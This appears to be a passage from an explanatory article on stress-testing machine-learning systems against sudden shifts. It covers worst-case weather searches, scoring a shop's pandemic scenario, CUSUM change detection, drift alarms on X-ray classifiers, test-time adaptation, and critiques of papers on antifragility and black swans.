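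The method can find storms that random changes would almost never produce. None of 1,000 forecasts with random changes of similar average size came close to the altered Fiona. This result also suggests that such a storm is very unlikely, though Hakim and Agrawal state that their method gives no probability for it.

The storm's plausibility depends partly on the penalty, which the user sets. With a penalty five times as heavy, the storm was about as strong as Sandy. With no penalty, the pressure fell to 896 hPa. Weather records provide an independent check. The air in the trough was at −22°C as the storm began to strengthen rapidly. Since 1963, the lowest temperature weather balloons had measured over Wallops Island, Virginia, at the same height, date and hour was −21°C. The trough is therefore close to the limit of observed temperatures, and a hurricane would have to arrive at the same time.

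The search could also be exploiting weaknesses in the weather model. Hakim and Agrawal had to add a second penalty because short-lived noise otherwise built up in the starting conditions. The model they searched with, NeuralGCM, combines physical equations with a learned component and divides the world into cells about 300 kilometres wide, which is too coarse to represent the core of a hurricane. Its ordinary forecast gave Fiona a pressure of 976 hPa or more, but the real figure was around 930 to 935. If the model can barely represent the hurricane, the search may change the surrounding weather only because that is what it can affect.

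When Hakim and Agrawal ran the same starting conditions in two finer versions of the model, the storm reached almost the same place, with pressures of 927 and 929 hPa. The learned parts of these versions were trained separately, so the storm is probably not a quirk of the coarse version. But all three versions share the same basic design, and even the finest has cells nearly 80 kilometres wide. A detailed traditional model could represent the hurricane's core, but they left a test in such a model for later work.

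## How is such a test scored, and what does passing it show?

Once testers have a scenario, they run the system through it and record the errors. To show how the system behaved at each stage, they need a profile over time instead of a single average:

- depth of the drop: how far performance falls at its worst
- time to detection: how long it takes to notice the problem
- time to fallback: how long the system keeps relying on the failing model
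- time to recovery: how long until performance is back at a level chosen in advance
- total harm: the damage added up over the whole episode, beyond that of normal days.

### Scoring the shop's pandemic scenario

Suppose the grocery shop makes 1,000 predictions a day and normally gets 100 wrong. Then pasta runs short, as in its pandemic scenario, and the model that always predicts "in stock" is wrong 660 times a day. Workers' reports arrive two days late, so the shop notices on day 3. It spends the rest of that day switching to a fallback that treats all pasta as missing. On day 15 the shelves are full again, but the shop keeps the fallback until the end of day 17 because the reports are still late.

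Some errors cost more than others. Suppose the shop loses $3 when it promises an item that turns out to be missing, and $1 when it wrongly lists an item as missing.

| Stage | Days | Wrong predictions a day | Extra errors | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, shortage | 1–3 | 660 | 1,680 | $5,040 |
| Fallback, shortage | 4–14 | 300 | 2,200 | $660 |
| Fallback, full shelves | 15–17 | 820 | 2,160 | $1,920 |
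| Whole episode | 1–17 | – | 6,040 | $7,620 |

Accuracy is lowest, at 18%, after the shortage has ended. A test that stopped when pasta came back would miss the worst three days, so testers have to keep testing until the system has returned to its normal model.

Without the fallback, the shop would have made 7,840 extra errors at a cost of $23,520. The fallback prevents only 23% of the errors but 68% of the cost, so a score that counted every error equally would make it look barely worth having. Two thirds of the remaining cost comes from the first three days, so the shop would gain more from noticing the change sooner than from improving the fallback.

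Testers also have to decide what counts as recovery. With pasta in stock 30% of the time, no rule based only on the kind of item can be right for more than 70% of orders. If recovery means a return to 90%, the shop can't meet that standard until its suppliers recover.

### How soon can software detect a change?

A standard detector called *CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum, adds up evidence of a change until the total reaches a threshold. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give its rule:

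new total = max(0, old total + log(f₁/f₀))

Here f₁ is the probability of the latest observation if the change has happened, and f₀ is its probability if it hasn't.

Suppose a model is normally wrong 5% of the time, and its developers want an alarm if that rises to 20%. Each wrong prediction adds log(0.20/0.05), or 1.39, to the total, and each correct one subtracts 0.17. At the normal error rate, the total tends to fall, though the rule stops it from going below zero. At a 20% error rate, it rises by 0.14 per prediction on average. With a threshold of 6.9, five wrong predictions in a row are enough to trigger an alarm.

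The average delay is roughly the threshold divided by the average evidence per observation. That average is the Kullback–Leibler distance between the new and old distributions, which testers can also use to limit a worst-case search.

| Error rate rises from 5% to | Evidence per prediction | Predictions until the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02 | About 330 |
| 20% | 0.14 | About 49 |
| 50% | 0.83 | About 8 |
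| 82% | 2.0 | About 4 |

Large shifts are therefore much easier to detect than small ones. The threshold of 6.9 is the natural logarithm of 1,000 and limits false alarms to about one per 1,000 predictions. According to *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), the time between false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold, while the detection delay grows only in proportion to it. Doubling the threshold to 13.8 would double the delay but reduce false alarms to about one in a million predictions.

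No detector can do much better than this when false alarms have to be rare. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) gives an intuitive explanation of the limit. The permitted rate of false alarms determines how much evidence the detector must collect, and each observation supplies only a limited amount.

The delays in the table assume that the developers guessed the new error rate correctly. If they prepared for 20% and the rate jumps to 82%, the detector needs about six predictions instead of four, which hardly matters. Tracking the wrong quantity is a much bigger mistake. A detector that tracks the shop's orders, for example, gets no evidence of the mill fire, however long it runs.

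The same delay in observations can also mean different lengths of time. In an example from Xie and colleagues, CUSUM needs 60 observations to detect a small change. That takes two months at one observation a day, or one second at 60 observations a second.

Waiting for labels adds to the time needed to detect a change. Suppose a lender grants 50 loans a day and learns after six months whether a borrower is keeping up with payments. If the error rate jumps from 5% to 20%, the lender needs about 49 outcomes, or one day's loans, to detect the change. The alarm then comes six months and a day after the change, when the lender has granted about 9,000 loans under the new conditions. A far larger shift, detectable from only four outcomes, would trigger the alarm less than a day earlier.

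In the shop's scenario, each report gives evidence of 0.91, so eight reports are enough, and nearly all of the detection time is spent waiting for them. The shop could get an earlier alarm by tracking orders. Pasta's share rises from 80% to 90%, which gives evidence of 0.037 per order, so the alarm would come after about 190 orders, well within the first day. But the same rise in pasta orders would improve the model's accuracy if the shelves were full, so the early alarm would show that something had changed, but not whether the change was harmful.

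### Alarms without harm

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (*Nature Communications*, 2024) tracked an X-ray classifier on real hospital data through the arrival of Covid-19. The drift detector compressed each image into 512 numbers, appended the classifier's outputs, and compared 500 images from one month with 500 from an earlier month. It detected both the start and the end of the first wave, each with a delay. The classifier's AUC, averaged over 14 conditions, stayed about the same throughout.

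The stable AUC is encouraging for those 14 conditions, but it doesn't show how the classifier handled Covid-19, which wasn't one of them. The average across conditions was also less sensitive than the scores for individual conditions, which moved more when the researchers artificially changed the mix of patients. The "true" diagnoses came from software that read radiologists' reports, and that software could itself have become less accurate during the pandemic.

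The artificial changes also show how many images a detector can need. With 500 images in each group, it missed even the largest increase in the share of men. With 4,000, it raised an alarm once 40% of the new group were added male patients. It detected added patients aged 18 to 35 when they made up 5% of the group, but those over 65 only at 30%. A small clinic may take months to collect 4,000 X-rays. The arrival of Covid-19 was detectable with 500 images, probably because it changed the X-rays much more.

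Checking a sample of true outcomes can also mislead if the sample no longer represents the patients. Suppose a model is wrong for 8% of men and 20% of women, and each month a hospital checks 90 men and 10 women to match its usual patient mix. It finds an error rate of 9.2%. If the patient mix reverses but the hospital still checks 90 men and 10 women, it still finds 9.2%, while the real rate has risen to 18.8%. An alarm triggered by the change in the model's inputs would alert the hospital that its sample needs to change.

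*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful* tests more directly what alarms mean. If a model adds two inputs, raising one by 5 and lowering the other by 5 changes the data but not the answer. The researchers made six changes of this kind inside two chest X-ray classifiers. In these classifiers, 1,024 internal numbers determine only five outputs, so the internal numbers can change in many ways without affecting the outputs. A detector that tracked the internal numbers raised an alarm every time, while one that tracked the outputs never did.

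They also altered the X-rays in 30 ways, such as by blurring or darkening them. The internal detector raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output detector in 52%. The internal signals predicted how much the classifiers' probabilities had worsened no better than always guessing the average damage, while three signals based on outputs did better. But an internal signal best predicted how much worse the classifiers became at ranking patients. The right detector therefore depends on which kind of harm matters. Even before the alterations, both classifiers fell short of the researchers' quality standard on these images, so the exact figures may not apply to better classifiers.

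Testers should record alarms and harm separately. A system that raises an alarm in every scenario gets a perfect detection score, but its staff may soon learn to ignore the alarms.

### When models adapt by themselves

Detecting a problem is useful only if something can be done about it. Retraining on true outcomes is slow and may not be enough. With quarterly retraining, the supply-chain models' coverage stayed below half of its target. Some image classifiers instead adapt to new pictures without waiting for the correct answers.

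Many layers of such a network rescale their values using an average and a spread recorded during training. BN-Adapt replaces these with those computed from the latest batch of pictures. TENT does the same and also adjusts the network to make its predictions more confident. EATA works like TENT but learns only from selected pictures, mainly those the network is already fairly confident about.

Rescaling can correct for a jump that self-training cannot handle. In the example with two classes, a sudden move of 2 put class A at 1 and class B at 3, both on the same side of the boundary. If the classes are equally common, the average of the new batch is 2, and subtracting it moves the classes back to −1 and 1. But if a batch contains only class A, with slight differences between cases, subtracting the average puts about half of the cases on the wrong side, even if nothing has shifted.

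*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) tested the three methods on small pictures with 15 kinds of damage, each at five strengths. Each of the 75 combinations started with a fresh copy of the model, so every test was a jump from clean pictures to damaged ones. The table gives the average accuracy.

| Strength of damage | Without adaptation | With TENT |
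|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.9% | 90.9% |
| 2 | 81.3% | 89.1% |
| 3 | 74.9% | 87.6% |
| 4 | 67.6% | 84.8% |
| 5 | 56.5% | 81.4% |

The other two methods had average gains of about 12 points, compared with 13 for TENT. Adaptation helped most after the largest shifts. Each method made the model worse in six or seven of the 75 combinations, mostly with mild changes such as slightly brighter pictures or thin fog. The unadapted model was already right at least 90% of the time on these, so it had little room to improve. A sensible design might therefore leave adaptation off until the system detects a large shift.

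In another test, the pictures had the strongest damage, and the type of damage changed every 32 batches for 256 batches without a reset. None of the methods collapsed. This is encouraging evidence about repeated abrupt changes, but only about damage to pictures. Every combination used the same 10,000 pictures, so the mix of categories and the correct answers never changed. No method of this kind could have helped the shop after the mill fire.

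In *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) developed a theory of how long such methods take to recover. They define recovery time as the number of steps after which the chance of an excess error above ε stays at or below δ. They prove upper and lower bounds on this time that match up to constant factors. Recovery takes longer when the acceptable excess error is smaller.

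"Excess" here is measured against the best model that the method could reach near its starting point, not against the model's accuracy before the shift. A model can therefore count as recovered while still making many mistakes.

The theory also assumes that near the starting model, following a signal that needs no labels (such as the model's own confidence) reduces the true error, apart from a limited mismatch. A large shift can break this assumption. After the sudden move in the two-class example, becoming more confident would only have reinforced the model's mistake. The theory also describes a changing stream as a series of stable periods. The error it allows in this description is at least as large as the biggest single jump, so the description is roughest for the most abrupt changes.

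Recovery is even slower when consecutive cases are similar. If the influence of past cases fades to a quarter of its strength with each step, a batch of 200 cases carries only as much information as 40 independent ones, according to the formula of Zhou and colleagues. A driverless car's camera has this problem because it records almost the same scene many times a second.

### How much does a pass prove?

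If the shop's system passes its pandemic scenario, the shop knows that this version of the system kept its losses below a stated limit when pasta was in stock 30% of the time and reports were two days late. The shop still doesn't know how likely the system is to survive the next crisis.

Past shocks are too few to show that a system rarely fails. If shocks are independent and a system fails in a share p of them, it passes n shocks in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably plausible after n straight passes.

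| Shocks passed, with no failures | Failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |

A thousand simulations of a pandemic count as only one shock, because they all share the designers' assumptions about what a pandemic changes. The scenarios also aren't a random sample of future shocks, since testers chose them.

A failure is much easier to interpret than a pass, because one realistic scenario that breaks the system is reason enough to fix it, regardless of how likely that exact event is.

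### Shocks that nobody has imagined

Nassim Taleb popularised the term *black swan* for rare, unexpected events with extreme consequences. *Preparing for Black Swans* (Jin, 2024) quotes S. Sagan's warning that "things that have never happened before happen all the time." Any scenario test covers only shocks that someone has imagined, so it may miss the worst ones, and passing it may make people feel safer than they are.

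Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position*, apply this objection to AI. They list "We passed *the* robustness test!" as a warning sign, because relying on a single test means treating the world as fixed. Language models, for example, pass their developers' safety tests, and then users find new ways around the safeguards. Jin and Lee recommend repeated tests, benchmarks that change as new failures appear, and a shared public record of weaknesses.

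The objection is correct that passing doesn't show how a system would handle a shock unlike any in the test. Scenario tests can still be useful, because some shocks that caught developers unprepared, such as the spread of face masks, were easy to imagine.

### Can a system gain from disorder?

Taleb also coined the word *antifragile* for things that improve under stress: "The resilient resists shocks and stays the same; the antifragile gets better." Muscles, for example, grow stronger when exercise strains them. Two of the papers try to turn the idea into a mathematical standard for AI.

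Jin scores a system by its *regret*, the total loss from its decisions minus the total loss from the best decision at each moment. Jin calls a system antifragile if its regret is h(V), where V measures how much conditions vary and h is non-negative and strictly concave, meaning that its slope keeps decreasing. For example, if h(V) = √V, quadrupling V from 100 to 400 only doubles regret, from 10 to 20.

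This is slower damage, not a benefit. If V can grow without limit, no function that fits the definition can fall. A curve of this shape that started to fall would keep falling at least as steeply and eventually drop below zero, which the definition rules out. More disorder therefore never brings such a system closer to the best decisions, so the system doesn't get better in the sense Taleb meant.

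Even this weaker goal may be impossible to achieve. Jin acknowledges earlier proofs that no method can achieve it when changes are unpredictable enough, and hopes that real environments have patterns a system can exploit. But Jin also notes that assuming such patterns may exclude the surprises the theory is meant to handle.

Jin and Lee instead define a system as antifragile if its average regret falls over time. Suppose a system's regret is 10 in the first month and 8 in every later month. The running average goes from 10 to 9 to 8.7 and keeps falling towards 8. The system counts as antifragile, although it stopped improving after the second month and may never have experienced a shock.

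A direct test of Taleb's idea would expose one of two copies of a system to a variety of shocks, then compare both copies on a kind of shock new to both. The experiment that trained small language models on tasks that changed partway through was fairly close to such a test, and its results were mixed.

### Black swans in an unchanging world

Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Black Swan Hypothesis* that black swans can occur even when the world doesn't change, because people can misjudge how likely or how bad an event is. For example, if a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, a ten-year record has about a 90% chance of containing no such disaster. A model trained on that record can then encounter something new to it even though the world hasn't changed.

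Their main real example, the 2008 bankruptcy of the investment bank Lehman Brothers, is weaker. They point out that Lehman went bankrupt within 72 hours, during which only investors' perception of it changed. But a bank depends on investors' willingness to lend, so a change in their beliefs was a change in Lehman's environment.

The paper's conclusions go further than its mathematics supports. Lee and colleagues define this kind of black swan as an event that has a small chance of happening but that people think is impossible, and whose harm they badly underestimate. Because misperception is part of this definition, it can't count as a discovery about where such events come from.

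According to one theorem, misperception never changes which plan looks best if the world has only two possible states. But suppose a family can pay $8 to insure against a 1% chance of losing $1,000. The expected loss is $10, so they should buy the insurance. If they perceive the 1% as 0.5%, the expected loss appears to be only $5, and they don't. Misperception changes their decision even though this world has only two states, unharmed and ruined. The proof excludes such cases because it assumes that all rewards before the last step are zero, but the theorem omits this condition. If anything, the error strengthens the paper's broader point, since misperception can do harm even in worlds with two states.

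Another theorem shows that misperception changes the best plan in at least one world with three states and two steps. A single example can't establish that the problem grows with the complexity of the world, which is what Lee and colleagues conclude from their theorems.

The paper's most useful result is that collecting more data doesn't correct people's estimates if they misperceive what happens to them, because they misperceive the new data too. The theorem gives a minimum for the remaining error, and this minimum shrinks to zero as perception becomes accurate. It is above zero only if the misperception begins with losses less than half as large as the worst possible one.

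Jin and Lee go further and call catastrophic failures inevitable in complex AI systems. They state that in any world with at least three states and two steps, one can construct a misperception that leads to a disastrous plan. This is false for a world in which every action always earns the same reward, since no plan there is worse than another. The larger problem is that the possibility of such a misperception doesn't make failure inevitable, because a system may never have it.

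Security researchers keep finding attacks that others had considered impractical, and AI researchers disagree so widely about extreme risks that some of them must be wrong. These patterns are good evidence that surprises will continue, but not that every complex system will suffer a catastrophic one.

### Scoring the response instead of the shock

Testers can partly answer Taleb's objection by scoring how a system responds, whatever the cause. For example, Waymo's new alert for a surge in requests should work whether a fire, a storm or a hacker has put out the traffic signals. The shop could mark a random 40% of its correct predictions as wrong, without inventing a cause or telling its staff, and time how long they take to notice and switch to the fallback.

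A detector tracks only the quantities its designers chose, and an unforeseen shock may leave all of them unchanged for a long time. Even a fast alarm helps little if the harm happens before it sounds. In the Flash Crash, prices collapsed within minutes, and the lender in the earlier example had granted thousands of loans before its first warning.

The fallback may fail for the same reason as the model. Asking a person doesn't help if the shock has overwhelmed the staff or cut the connection to them. Stopping is usually safe for a driverless car, but not if it blocks a fire engine. Recovery also depends on whether conditions stay stable long enough to learn from, and whether any model could predict well under them.

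Someone therefore still has to imagine which events could disable the alarm or make the fallback dangerous. This task is narrower than imagining every possible shock, and it suits a reverse stress test that starts by assuming the fallback made things worse.
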